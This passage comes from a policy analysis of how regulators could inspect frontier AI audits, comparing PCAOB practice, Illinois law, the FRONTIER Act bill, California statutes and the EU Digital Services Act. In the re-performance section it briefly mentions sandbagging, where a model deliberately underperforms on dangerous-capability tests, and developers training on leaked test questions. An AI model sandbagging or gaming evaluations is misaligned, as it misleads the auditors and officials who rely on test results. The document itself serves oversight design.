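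There is less reason to copy the change of emphasis itself. It makes sense at a firm with thousands of audits, because inspectors can read only a few dozen of them. An AI auditor might have three clients. An inspector would probably learn more from reading a good part of all three files than from studying the firm's procedures, which may be only a year old.

### Publishing part of the result

Before the PCAOB publishes an inspection report, the inspected firm gets at least 30 days to respond to a draft. The PCAOB attaches the response to the published report, leaving out any passages the firm can reasonably claim are confidential. Part I of the report describes the deficiencies in individual audits. Its first section covers audits where the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion, and later sections cover other rule breaches, including apparent breaches of the independence rules. The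 report names the audit firm but identifies each client only by a letter and usually an industry, such as "Issuer A" in health care.

Part II contains criticisms of the firm's quality control and is initially confidential. If the firm fixes the problems to the PCAOB's satisfaction within 12 months, the criticisms stay confidential. Otherwise, the board publishes them. The board also sends the final report to the Securities and Exchange Commission and, in appropriate detail, to state regulators, so others in government can know about criticisms that the public never sees.

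Anonymity would be difficult to preserve in AI auditing. The PCAOB already omits a client's industry when naming it would identify the client. If an AI auditor has two clients and one of them is known for a particular product, calling it "Developer A" would not hide its identity. An oversight body would probably have to choose between naming the developer and describing the deficiency so vaguely that readers learn little. It could still publish most of what matters about the auditor without describing the developer's systems. For example, it could state that the auditor reported 50 of 80 test results and recorded no reason for excluding the rest, without revealing a trade secret.

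The 12-month period would also need to be shorter. A year is reasonable for an accounting firm whose clients change slowly, but a frontier developer may release several models in that time. An auditor with a known weakness in its methods could approve them all before anyone outside government learned of the weakness.

### Doing part of the audit again

An inspector who only reads the file depends on the auditor having recorded events accurately. Repeating part of the audit (re-performance) reduces this dependence. Brundage and colleagues give re-performance by a separate auditor as an example of an effective inspection method. Re-performance would go further than PCAOB inspectors normally can, since repeating a financial auditor's checks would often require the company's own records.

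What an inspector learns depends on how much of the work they repeat. The easiest option is to have someone rescore the stored transcripts without seeing the original scores. This requires no access to the model and shows whether the auditor graded the answers fairly. Sending the same 50 requests again takes more work and tests whether the log is genuine. But in the invented example, this would closely reproduce the misleading 18%, because the developer would still have written 40 of the requests. To expose that problem, the inspector would have to write new requests and compare the failure rates.

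A successful repetition can therefore provide less assurance than it appears to. If the first auditor used a weak method, a second auditor who copies it will get the same reassuring result. Repetition may also miss sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly on a test of dangerous abilities, because a model that did this once may well do it again.

#### The model has changed

Suppose the inspector sends the same 50 requests six months later and 25 get through, instead of nine. The auditor may have hidden failures, or the developer may have since loosened the filter. Without the original system, the inspector can't tell which. Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so this problem would be common. The developer may also have withdrawn the model.

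The developer could remedy this by preserving a snapshot of whatever the auditor tested. The snapshot would need to include the filters, standing instructions and connected tools as well as the weights, because they all affect the result. The auditor could record a cryptographic hash of the files (a short code that changes if anyone alters them), so that the inspector could later check that the snapshot is the same one.

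Storing the files is cheap compared with training a model, though running an old model may require old software, and every extra copy adds a risk of theft. It would usually be safer for the developer to keep the snapshot than to send it to the oversight body. The developer needn't keep it for the seven years required for financial audit files. PCAOB inspectors generally choose recently completed audits, and if AI inspectors did the same, a year or two would cover most cases.

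Snapshots don't help with the parts of the audit that concern people. An inspector can't repeat an employee interview under the original conditions, because the employee has already heard the questions and may have discussed them with colleagues or a lawyer. For these parts, the inspector would have to rely on the auditor's notes and on records the developer made at the time, such as release checklists and decision logs.

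#### The answers vary

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and instructions the next. Developers can turn off most of this randomness, but small numerical differences between computers can still change an answer. The auditor may also have tested with the randomness on because customers use the model that way.

Some disagreement between the two runs is therefore normal. If the true failure rates in the invented example were 5% on the developer's 40 requests and 70% on the auditor's ten, between five and 13 requests would get through in about 98% of honest repetitions. A second run with 12 failures would be no reason to suspect the auditor, but one with 25 would be. The inspector should decide before the run how large a difference would count as a discrepancy, and send each request several times to estimate how often it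 gets through.

#### The questions have leaked

The first audit also exposes the test, because a developer that logs the auditor's prompts could train on them just as it could on published questions. Brundage and colleagues want developers to commit not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest adding canary data, which is distinctive text that can later show whether a model was trained on the test.

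An inspector who repeats the audit exactly on a snapshot of the model avoids this problem, because a frozen model can't have learned the questions since the original audit. Testing the current model still requires fresh questions, and if inspectors share those with every auditor, the new questions will leak too.

#### The inspector lacks the auditor's access

An auditor may have tested a version of the model without safeguards, adjusted its training to bring out hidden abilities, or looked at its internal workings. An official with an ordinary customer account can't repeat any of that. The inspector also needs computing power, and Brundage and colleagues say auditors should have enough for re-runs, among other things. They also recommend secure test environments in which the developer can't watch or influence the tests. These would be at least as useful to an inspector as to the original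 auditor.

Hiring a second auditor would supply the expertise but introduce new conflicts of interest. In such a small market, the second auditor is probably a competitor of the first and might be too eager to find fault with it. Or it might be too lenient, because the first auditor could be checking the second auditor's work next year. It may also want the developer as a client. An oversight body could reduce these problems by choosing and paying the second auditor itself, and by having its own staff read both sets of transcripts.

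### Fixing the plan in advance

Brundage and colleagues also recommend pre-registration, a practice from the sciences in which researchers write down their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results. If the auditor in the invented example had registered a plan to test 80 requests and accept a failure rate of at most 5%, it would have had trouble claiming that the filter works "broadly" after testing 50 requests and finding an 18% failure rate. The inspector could have spotted the discrepancy by comparing the plan with the report, without running the model.

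The auditor should file the plan with the oversight body or another neutral party, because a developer that saw it in advance could prepare for the test. The plan also shouldn't be too rigid. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to change the scope as they learn more, and they consider it essential to include loosely structured attempts to break a system, which can find new kinds of failure. An auditor that discovers a worrying weakness partway through should pursue it, even if it falls outside the plan. The auditor could register the core tests, log the exploratory ones separately, and give a dated reason for each departure from the plan.

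Pre-registration mainly binds the auditor. Repeating the tests also requires the developer to preserve the snapshot, provide a secure place to run it and give the inspector access, so an oversight body would need legal powers over both the auditor and the developer.

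## What do American laws and bills let the oversight body see?

Illinois is the only state that requires frontier AI audits, but its officials will get a redacted report and have no right to see the auditor's working papers. A bill in Congress would give federal officials nearly everything from assessments of the largest developers, but perhaps not from ordinary compliance audits. California regulates AI auditors but doesn't yet require any developer to hire one.

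### Illinois officials get redactions even on request

Starting in 2028, Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires an annual compliance audit of any developer that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General share oversight.

The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of any documents it has published under the Act. It must also keep a full copy of the auditor's report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted version and sends the redacted version to both offices, but the state doesn't get the full copy.

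Either office can then request access to the report, but the clause grants access only "with redactions", which are allowed on the same grounds as in published documents. The official may therefore receive the same copy they already have.

Officials could argue for a more generous reading. The developer may make only those redactions that are "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. A redaction that is necessary in a public document may be unnecessary in a copy that an official reads in private. On this reading, the state can ask for a fuller copy than the public gets, and if it can't, the clause on requests does almost nothing. But a developer that refused would have a decent case, because the list of grounds covers documents that a developer publishes, and the clause on requests mentions redactions twice.

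The developer must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the removed text for five years. Nobody has the job of checking the justifications. The Attorney General could sue over a report with too many redactions, arguing that it doesn't meet the Act's requirements, but would have to start the case without reading the removed text.

The Act's public-records clause exempts unredacted audit reports, and an auditor's "materials, work papers, notes, or derivative documents", from disclosure under the state's Freedom of Information Act if either office comes to hold them. This removes one of the better reasons for keeping such documents from the state, that a competitor could file a records request for them. It is therefore stranger that no clause gives the state a right to obtain them.

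The state might still obtain them in other ways. A developer could hand them over voluntarily. The Attorney General could demand them in a lawsuit, but officials would first need to suspect a violation, and a heavily redacted report gives them little evidence of one. An employee who works on the developer's most serious safety risks could pass them to the state, because the Act protects such employees when they reasonably believe that the developer has broken it. The auditor has less freedom, because the developer may bind it to confidentiality and the Act makes no exception for an auditor that wants to show the state its file.

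The redactions are hard to explain as distrust of state officials, because developers must send the agency other sensitive information. They must submit a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months, and the agency must limit access to staff who need to know. If the agency can keep those summaries secure, it could probably do the same for an audit report, though a full report may contain more information that a thief could use.

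Illinois might eventually stop receiving even the redacted audit report from some developers. The Act lets a developer comply by instead following a federal law or guidance document that the agency has designated as equivalent. The federal rule must require independent audits about as strict as Illinois's, but the conditions don't expressly include sending the audit report to Illinois.

### How limits on note-taking could leave little to inspect

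An Illinois developer can require the auditor to read materials on site, restrict its note-taking, and forbid it to copy, keep or remove the materials. These limits serve a security purpose, because an auditor with a small security team would be an attractive target for anyone who wanted to know how a developer protects its model weights. But they can also prevent the auditor from building a file that anyone could inspect later.

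In another invented example, a developer's framework promises a set of safety tests before every release. The developer puts the records of 40 releases on a laptop in a meeting room. The auditor reads 15 of them and finds that two contain no tests. The developer says these were minor updates, and the auditor accepts this and reports that the developer has substantially complied with its framework. The auditor may not copy anything or take its handwritten notes out of the room, and the developer destroys the notes after the audit.

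A year later, an official wants to know whether the audit was any good. The auditor has its contract, its travel receipts and the report. The developer may still have the 40 release records, but they don't show which 15 the auditor read. If the official finds the two releases without tests, the auditor might have missed them, in which case it should probably read more records, or it might have seen them and been too lenient, in which case it may be too close to its client. The official can only find out which by asking the auditor, which has an incentive to give the more flattering answer.

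The Act appears to allow all of this. Only the developer, not the auditor, has to keep any records. The developer must keep the report and the redacted text, but not the evidence behind the auditor's conclusions.

The Act also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which in financial auditing include documentation rules like the PCAOB's. An auditor could reasonably object to limits on notes and copies on this basis, but the clause that specifically permits those limits would probably prevail, especially while frontier AI auditing has no accepted standards of its own.

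The public might not learn that the auditor worked under such limits. The report must describe the audit's methodology and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed, but the Act doesn't require it to list restrictions or refusals, though a careful auditor would probably do so anyway.

Some developers want similar limits elsewhere. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, quotes a framework that Anthropic published in June. Anthropic proposed that independent evaluators see the unredacted version of a developer's latest risk report and publish their own review, including their opinion of the redactions. They could publish largely what they liked, but could not "copy, retain, or disclose confidential information" such as a model's architecture, cost or size. The ban on disclosure protects this information from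 the public, but the ban on retention could also keep it out of a file that only an inspector would open.

The auditor and developer could keep the evidence secure without destroying it. The auditor could take whatever notes it needed on the developer's premises, and the developer could store them there in a sealed file. The auditor would keep an index and a cryptographic hash of the contents. The law would have to require the developer to preserve the file for some years and open it to inspectors. An auditor could ask for these terms in its contract today, but an Illinois developer is free to refuse.

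### The FRONTIER Act's compliance audits

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set up a national system under a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other representatives. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to two committees the same day, and it was still in committee in early September. In mid-November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was still calling the lack of federal AI rules a vacuum for his state to fill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

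The bill would require annual compliance audits for frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need continuing adequacy assessments by a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO).

For compliance audits, the bill follows the Illinois Act closely, often word for word. The developer may restrict the auditor's notes and copies in the same way, and only the developer must keep the full report. Within 30 days, the developer sends a redacted copy to the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General and any state attorney general who has opted in. The two federal officials can request access, but only to a redacted report.

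However, a later clause in the same section seems to give the Under Secretary the full report. A developer that redacts something it publishes under that section must send the Under Secretary "an unredacted copy of the publication in which such redaction is made", and the audit report is one of the things it has to publish. The Illinois Act has no similar clause.

#### The case for a full report

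The clause applies to any "report or other information" that a developer publishes under the section, and a redacted audit report easily fits that description. The drafters also linked the two provisions by having the clause on requests for the audit report refer to the same subsection on redactions.

The clause on redacted copies still has a purpose under this reading. The duty to send an unredacted copy covers only the Under Secretary, so the Attorney General and the state attorneys general would still depend on the redacted version.

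#### The case for a redacted report

Courts often prefer a specific rule to a general one, and the specific rule for audit reports gives the Under Secretary a redacted copy. Letting the Under Secretary request that copy would be odd if the full report were already on file. The drafters may have meant the general rule mainly for other publications, like the safety framework or the report that accompanies a new model.

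The sponsors' description of the bill, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, also supports this reading at least slightly. It mentions that the redacted audit report goes to the Under Secretary and doesn't mention an unredacted one. But the summary is short and leaves out a lot, including any mention of the duty to send unredacted copies.

The first reading seems somewhat stronger, because the words cover audit reports and nothing in the clause excludes them. But a developer could dispute it in good faith, and Congress could settle the matter with one sentence. Otherwise, the Under Secretary might be able to settle it by regulation, since the bill allows rules on redaction procedures, though a court could still disagree.

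This matters more than it would in Illinois, because the federal bill also lets a developer redact details of its "risk-prevention mechanisms", a ground for redaction that Illinois lacks. In an audit of safeguards, almost everything of interest concerns these mechanisms. The developer with the leaky weapons filter, for example, could probably use this ground to cut the whole account of the test. An official who received only the redacted report might learn less than an Illinois official would.

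If the Under Secretary does get the full compliance report, the bill doesn't exempt it from the federal Freedom of Information Act. The bill's exemption covers only documents that officials receive under the section on IVO assessments, and compliance audits fall under a different section. The government could still rely on the Act's general exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information, but it might have to defend each refusal to disclose separately. The missing exemption is at most weak evidence that the drafters didn't expect officials to receive full compliance reports, because the bill also doesn't exempt the unredacted frameworks, which the drafters clearly did expect officials to receive.

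Neither reading would give anyone the compliance auditor's working papers.

### The FRONTIER Act's IVO assessments

The rules for the largest developers are much stronger. An IVO would assess whether a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate. It would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.

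The timing is valuable because the developer can't redact a report that the government already has. The bill allows redactions only in the public version. It also requires a senior official of the IVO to certify that the report omits no material information. But the bill doesn't stop an IVO from showing the developer a draft beforehand, so the developer could still persuade the IVO to drop a finding. The Under Secretary would have to look in the supporting materials to discover this.

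The developer also has less control over the IVO's access. It may impose security rules, but they must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO's report must describe any material limit on its scope, access or information. An IVO working in the meeting room with the 40 release records would at least have had to tell the government about the ban on copies if the ban had materially limited its work.

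#### Working papers, with a possible gap

The developer and the IVO must both keep the unredacted report and its "supporting materials" for at least five years after the assessment, and give them to the Under Secretary and the Attorney General on request. A subcontractor has the same duties for its part of the work, so the main IVO couldn't avoid these duties by, for example, sending the biosecurity tests to another firm.

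This comes closer than anything else in these American texts to the third level of access, where officials can read the working papers and have someone repeat the work. The retention duty also limits the note-taking problem, because a developer could hardly insist that an IVO destroy records that federal law required it to keep. The two might still argue over whether the IVO could keep those records in its own office.

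The bill doesn't define supporting materials, and a narrow definition would miss some of the most useful evidence. In the weapons-filter example, the logs of the 30 unreported requests undermine the report, so a lenient IVO might claim it had no duty to keep them. The bill calls for regulations on minimum requirements for assessments, so the Under Secretary could prevent this with a rule like the PCAOB's on contradictory evidence.

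#### Repeating an assessment

The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". Other permitted reasons include checking whether the developer has made recommended corrections and following up on a serious incident. The bill doesn't limit how often the Under Secretary may use this power to order re-performance, provided the assessment is necessary for one of these purposes.

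The second assessor would have a right of access to the developer's systems and staff, which solves one of the harder problems with repeating an audit. But the bill doesn't specify who would choose the assessor. The Under Secretary can require the developer to "obtain" an assessment, which suggests that the developer might pick and pay the firm. Alternatively, the Under Secretary can require a licensed IVO to prepare a report. This would presumably allow the Under Secretary to name a different IVO, but it would also allow the Under Secretary to have the original IVO check its own work, which would be much less informative.

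The bill wouldn't give government staff the right to run the tests themselves. It also doesn't require the developer to preserve a snapshot of the model and its safeguards, so the second assessor might not be able to test the same system.

#### Disputes over redactions

Within 30 days of receiving an assessment report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It sends the redacted copy to the Attorney General, to state attorneys general who have opted in, and to the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary already has the full report and can compare the two versions.

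Any of these officials who thinks a redaction goes too far can ask the Under Secretary to review it. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide whether the redaction was reasonably necessary, and may read the full report in private to do so. Illinois has no such procedure. This review fixes the main weakness of the arbitration that Brundage and colleagues proposed, because the person deciding can read the redacted text.

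The procedure still depends on an official noticing a problem. A state attorney general who sees only a black bar and a vague label may not know there is anything to dispute. The public can't request a review.

The bill also leaves unclear how much the states would see. Under one clause, state attorneys general who opt in get redacted copies. Another lets them opt in to "receive reports" under the subsections that govern the full assessment reports and the IVO's urgent updates, which a state could read as a right to the full versions. But the clause on unredacted materials names only the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General. If states did get full reports, dozens of offices might hold copies. The bill's public-records exemption wouldn't clearly protect those copies, because it covers disclosures to the Under Secretary under the federal Freedom of Information Act, and states have their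 own records laws.

#### Updates between reports

The IVO must also send the Under Secretary a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The developer gets it at the same time. This partly addresses audits that quickly go out of date.

The government learns less directly about how the developer plans to fix problems. After each regular report, the developer gives the IVO its plan, and the IVO gives the developer a signed opinion on whether the plan is adequate. The developer then sends the Under Secretary a summary of the main findings, which must also cover the IVO's opinion. An official could probably request the opinion itself as supporting material.

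#### The effect on Illinois

The bill would stop states from enforcing laws that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning third-party audits of catastrophic risk. Trahan's office lists the Illinois law, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the bill's targets. If Congress passed the bill in its current form, officials would probably gain a lot of access to assessments of the very largest developers. For companies below that threshold, they would get the full compliance report on one reading of the bill and almost nothing on the other.

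There may be a way around this for the largest companies, which would need both kinds of examination. An IVO might well rely on the latest compliance audit when assessing a developer. The full compliance report would then arguably be part of the IVO's supporting materials, so the Under Secretary could request it.

### California keeps the records but doesn't collect them

Newsom signed two laws in September 2026 that mostly regulate AI auditors. Neither requires a developer to undergo an audit, and neither routinely sends an audit report to the state.

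The first law provides for the state to designate qualified IVOs. The Government Operations Agency must set the criteria and procedures by January 1, 2028, according to the chaptered text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The law expressly doesn't require any company to hire an IVO, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the framework as voluntary.

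Each designated IVO must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report. The report summarizes the IVO's standards and methods and describes any relevant changes to its governance or funding and any changes to the information in its application. The IVO can redact the report on grounds much like those in Illinois. The agency could learn from the report that an IVO has a sensible method for testing weapons safeguards, but not whether a particular developer's safeguards passed.

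An earlier version of SB 813 would also have required IVOs to report annually on whether existing evaluation resources and safeguards were adequate to deal with observed and potential risks. State officials still wouldn't have received full audit reports, but they would have learned something about the industry as well as the IVOs.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or dropping an IVO. It has to consider, among other things, poor documentation and material misrepresentations in audit reports. The agency would struggle to identify either without reading the reports and some of the files behind them. SB 813 gives the agency no explicit right to read them, although it might be able to make access a condition of designation.

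The second law comes closer. Under CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors who check AI systems for compliance with California law must register with the same agency from January 1, 2029. The auditor gives its report to the audited company, and the state gets no copy. The report must include the documentation needed to show the basis for the results, and describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in the auditor's access.

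The auditor must then keep the report and the documentation behind its results for at least ten years, twice as long as the FRONTIER Act requires. Illinois requires nothing from the auditor. If somebody reports misconduct, the agency may investigate and obtain "information reasonably necessary" to decide whether the auditor has broken the law. That could well include the full report and the working papers, and AB 1405 doesn't allow redactions in them. It allows trade-secret redactions only in the operating procedure that an auditor files when it registers.

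This power is only useful if somebody complains, and few outsiders would have grounds to, since competitors and journalists won't have read the report. The audited company probably won't complain about a report that was too favorable. The most likely complainant is an employee of the audit firm, and AB 1405 protects employees who come forward. Still, a firm might never face an investigation if all its staff are satisfied with two days of testing.

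Complaints about licensed accountants and accounting firms follow a separate route, in which the California Board of Accountancy investigates under its existing powers and reports its findings to the agency, so the agency may see the board's conclusions without seeing the audit file. AB 1405 lacks an equivalent of Illinois's public-records exemption for full reports and working papers, so the agency would have to rely on California's general rules to keep them confidential.

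#### What the governor's experts recommended

California may soon go further. In September, Newsom signed an executive order that sped up work on both laws. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the agency must now publish its criteria for IVOs by May 1, 2027 and finish the main work on the auditor registry by December 1, 2027. The order also asked for advice on whether to put independent auditors in developers' offices and have them verify the safety documents that companies file with the state.

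On November 18, Newsom released the resulting recommendations from four expert advisers, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reported that the advisers want the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. According to CalMatters, they also recommend that the state license IVOs, have the power to revoke those licences, and consider choosing which IVO does each evaluation.

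Neither outlet reported a recommendation about who should receive the full results. Assigning auditors would make them less dependent on developers, but the state would still need a way to check whether they had done the work properly. An auditor based in a developer's office might see far more than one who visits for a few weeks and still send the state only a two-page summary. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7, so the package could still include a clause on full reports and working papers.

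### Earlier bills in California and New York

California's legislature had already passed a bill with broader access in 2024. SB 1047 would have required annual third-party audits and let the state's Attorney General see the unredacted report on request. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. Illinois legislators later adopted a similar audit requirement but dropped the right to an unredacted copy.

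New York's RAISE Act also originally required an annual audit, but legislators removed the requirement before they passed the bill in June 2025. New York officials will therefore have no mandatory audit report to request when the law takes effect in January 2027. Summaries that list an audit requirement are probably describing the early version.

### Who gets what

| Law or bill | Who gets which version | When | Working papers |
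|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois compliance audit (law, audits from 2028) | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General get the redacted report | Within 30 days of the developer receiving it; a request may add nothing | No right to them, and the auditor needn't keep any |
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit (bill) | The Under Secretary, the US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general get the redacted report. On one reading, the Under Secretary also gets the full report | Redacted report within 30 days; no separate deadline for the full one | No right to them, and the auditor needn't keep any |
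| FRONTIER Act IVO assessment (bill) | The Under Secretary gets the full report. The US Attorney General gets the redacted report, and the full one on request. Participating state attorneys general get the redacted report and possibly the full one | Full report at the same time as the developer, at least every six months; redacted report within 30 days | Yes, for the two federal officials on request; the developer and the IVO keep them for five years |
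| California AB 1405 (law, registration from 2029) | The Government Operations Agency gets no report routinely, but can probably obtain the full one in an investigation | After somebody reports misconduct | Probably, in an investigation; the auditor keeps them for ten years |
| California SB 813 (law, IVO criteria due in 2027) | The Government Operations Agency and the Legislature get the IVO's report on its own methods and funding, with redactions, but no audit reports | Every year | No explicit right to them |

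## What does European law let regulators see?

European regulators already receive complete private audit reports on online platforms, but not on AI models. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. Developers of general-purpose AI models have no such duty. The EU relies mainly on giving officials direct access to these developers.

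### Two regulators get the full report

Article 42 of the DSA requires a platform to send its audit report without undue delay to the European Commission, which supervises the largest services, and to the national regulator in the country where the platform is based. The platform must publish the report within three months of receiving it.

The platform may remove information from the public version if publication might reveal its own or its users' confidential information, seriously weaken the service's security, undermine public security or harm users. These grounds are about as broad as those in Illinois. But a platform that removes anything must send both regulators the complete report with a statement of its reasons, so officials can check each reason against the removed text. The public has no right to the statement. Article 42 has no special procedure for disputing a removal, though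 the Commission could presumably treat an excessive one as a breach of the duty to publish.

Auditors must keep what they learn confidential, but Article 37, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, doesn't let this duty interfere with supervision or enforcement. A platform would therefore struggle to use a confidentiality clause to keep a finding from the Commission.

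The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out what the report must contain. Besides its conclusions on each legal obligation, the auditor must include:

- the methods it planned before it started, and any changes it made later
- a justification of the size of each sample and how it chose the sample
- its contracts with the platform, as an annex
- the reasons whenever it couldn't reach a conclusion

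The first of these resembles pre-registration, although the auditor doesn't have to file the plan in advance. The auditor must also choose its samples without interference from the platform. If the invented weapons filter belonged to a platform, an auditor that let the platform supply 40 of the 50 test requests would probably break this rule, and the Commission could discover the breach by reading the report.

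The platform must give the auditor all the data it needs and access to systems, staff and premises. Under the regulation's preamble, the platform also shouldn't use its contract to limit how the auditor collects and processes evidence. A ban on taking notes away, like the one Illinois allows, would be hard to reconcile with this.

### The Commission can also demand the auditor's files

Article 67 lets the Commission demand information about a suspected infringement from the platform and from other businesses likely to know about it, expressly including the audit firm. Under Article 69, officials can inspect these businesses' premises, examine and copy records, and ask staff for explanations. An audit firm that gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover.

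Article 72 also lets the Commission check a platform itself, by ordering access to its databases and algorithms, requiring it to keep documents, and appointing outside experts to help. Together, these powers let the Commission see everything from the redacted report to the working papers, and repeat the auditor's tests.

The Commission's powers to demand audit files under the Digital Services Act (DSA) are meant for investigating platforms. No European body routinely reviews a sample of DSA audit files to check the auditors' work, as the PCAOB does in finance. If officials don't suspect the platform of breaking the law, they have no obvious basis for demanding the file, even if the report looks careless. Some of the evidence may also be gone by the time they ask, because the delegated regulation sets rules for the quality of audit evidence but not for how long the auditor must keep it.

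### What the published audits look like

The first audits, published in late 2024, covered 19 services. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reported that three of the Big Four accounting firms (EY, Deloitte and KPMG) audited 17 of them. FTI Consulting audited X, and a smaller firm, Holistic AI, audited Wikipedia, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments*. Many of the large firms already had business relationships with the platforms.

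In the second round, in 2025, 19 of the 23 services with published reports received a negative overall opinion, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). (KPMG competes in the market it is analysing.) However, under the delegated regulation, a single negative conclusion on any obligation should be enough to make the whole opinion negative. Negative conclusions on individual obligations fell from 11% in the first round to 6% in the second, while fully positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. These percentages can't show whether the platforms improved or the auditors became more lenient.

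Researchers have been fairly critical of the work behind these opinions. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined the audits of 19 services and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors of eight platforms assessed one duty, concerning the disclosure of paid content by influencers. The auditors seemed to understand the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour, yet they found every platform compliant.

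The results most relevant to AI concern the DSA's duties to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. The delegated regulation requires a demanding adequacy assessment, in which auditors judge whether a platform's safeguards are reasonable, proportionate and effective. But Albert found that first-round auditors mostly checked whether platforms had documented a process. For example, platforms must do an extra risk assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this assessment, but didn't say whether any particular feature should have had one.

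Auditors had some excuse, since the law offered few benchmarks and the delegated regulation has them base their criteria on the platform's own. If legislators ask for an adequacy assessment without supplying a standard, auditors may well produce a compliance audit instead, and sending officials the full report wouldn't fix that.

It's hard to know how much redaction contributes to the reports' weaknesses. Albert reported that researchers consistently found auditors' accounts of their methods and evidence too vague to follow. KPMG also found the reports inconsistent about how auditors had tested each obligation. Only someone with the complete report can tell whether the platform cut the detail or the auditor never supplied it.

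### Auditors that decline to judge

The full report is of little use to the Commission on questions the auditor chose not to answer. In the first round of audits, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok declined to give conclusions on systemic-risk duties that the Commission was already investigating. They were following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG. The group's stated reason is that the Commission may have relevant evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

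The stated reason is weaker than it sounds. An auditor never has all the evidence, but it can explain which evidence its opinion is based on. An independent opinion is also more useful to the Commission before it decides than after.

FTI ignored the guidance when it audited X. It was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on the systemic-risk duties, and it reported that X claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but never provided it. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's open investigation among other reasons. X then hired BDO, a member of the coalition, and BDO withheld its conclusions on matters the Commission was investigating.

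Changing auditors doesn't always produce a gentler report. KPMG audited AliExpress in the first round, and FTI took over later. In the 2026 reports, AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its marketplace as very low, while FTI found that the company hadn't shown that its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit products were effective enough (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). FTI also rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

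Withheld opinions were still common in 2026, though some platforms had not published their reports by December 1. Scott and Jahangir found that KPMG didn't assess TikTok's measures to protect minors, among other things, and that Deloitte left seven potential risks out of its audit of the online shop Shein. When Albert wrote in December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed the practice. It opened an evaluation of the whole DSA on December 4, 2026, but The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* doesn't list audits among the parts under review. That list may be incomplete.

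### Has the Commission used the full reports?

The Commission doesn't appear to have based any public enforcement decision on a complete audit report, or to have obtained an auditor's files for such a decision. Albert pointed out that the €120 million fine against X in December 2025 rested on the Commission's own legal findings. The fine concerned transparency rather than systemic risk. Most visible enforcement has started with requests to platforms for information. KPMG counted 58 of these requests by January 2026, of which 15 led to investigations.

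Regulators have used the audits as background. In November 2025, the Commission and national regulators published an overview of systemic risks that drew partly on audit reports, according to an official summary reproduced in Fackel's *The EU's 1st Report on 'Systemic Risks' under the Digital Services Act*. Officials may also read the full reports to decide where to investigate, which the public would rarely see. The lack of visible cases is therefore only weak evidence that the full reports are useless, and better evidence that the Commission's power over auditors' files is still largely untested.

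### What AI developers give the AI Office

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. It doesn't require them to hire an auditor. Many developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out one way to meet these duties. The Code's Safety and Security chapter entitles the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to two documents without the usual redactions.

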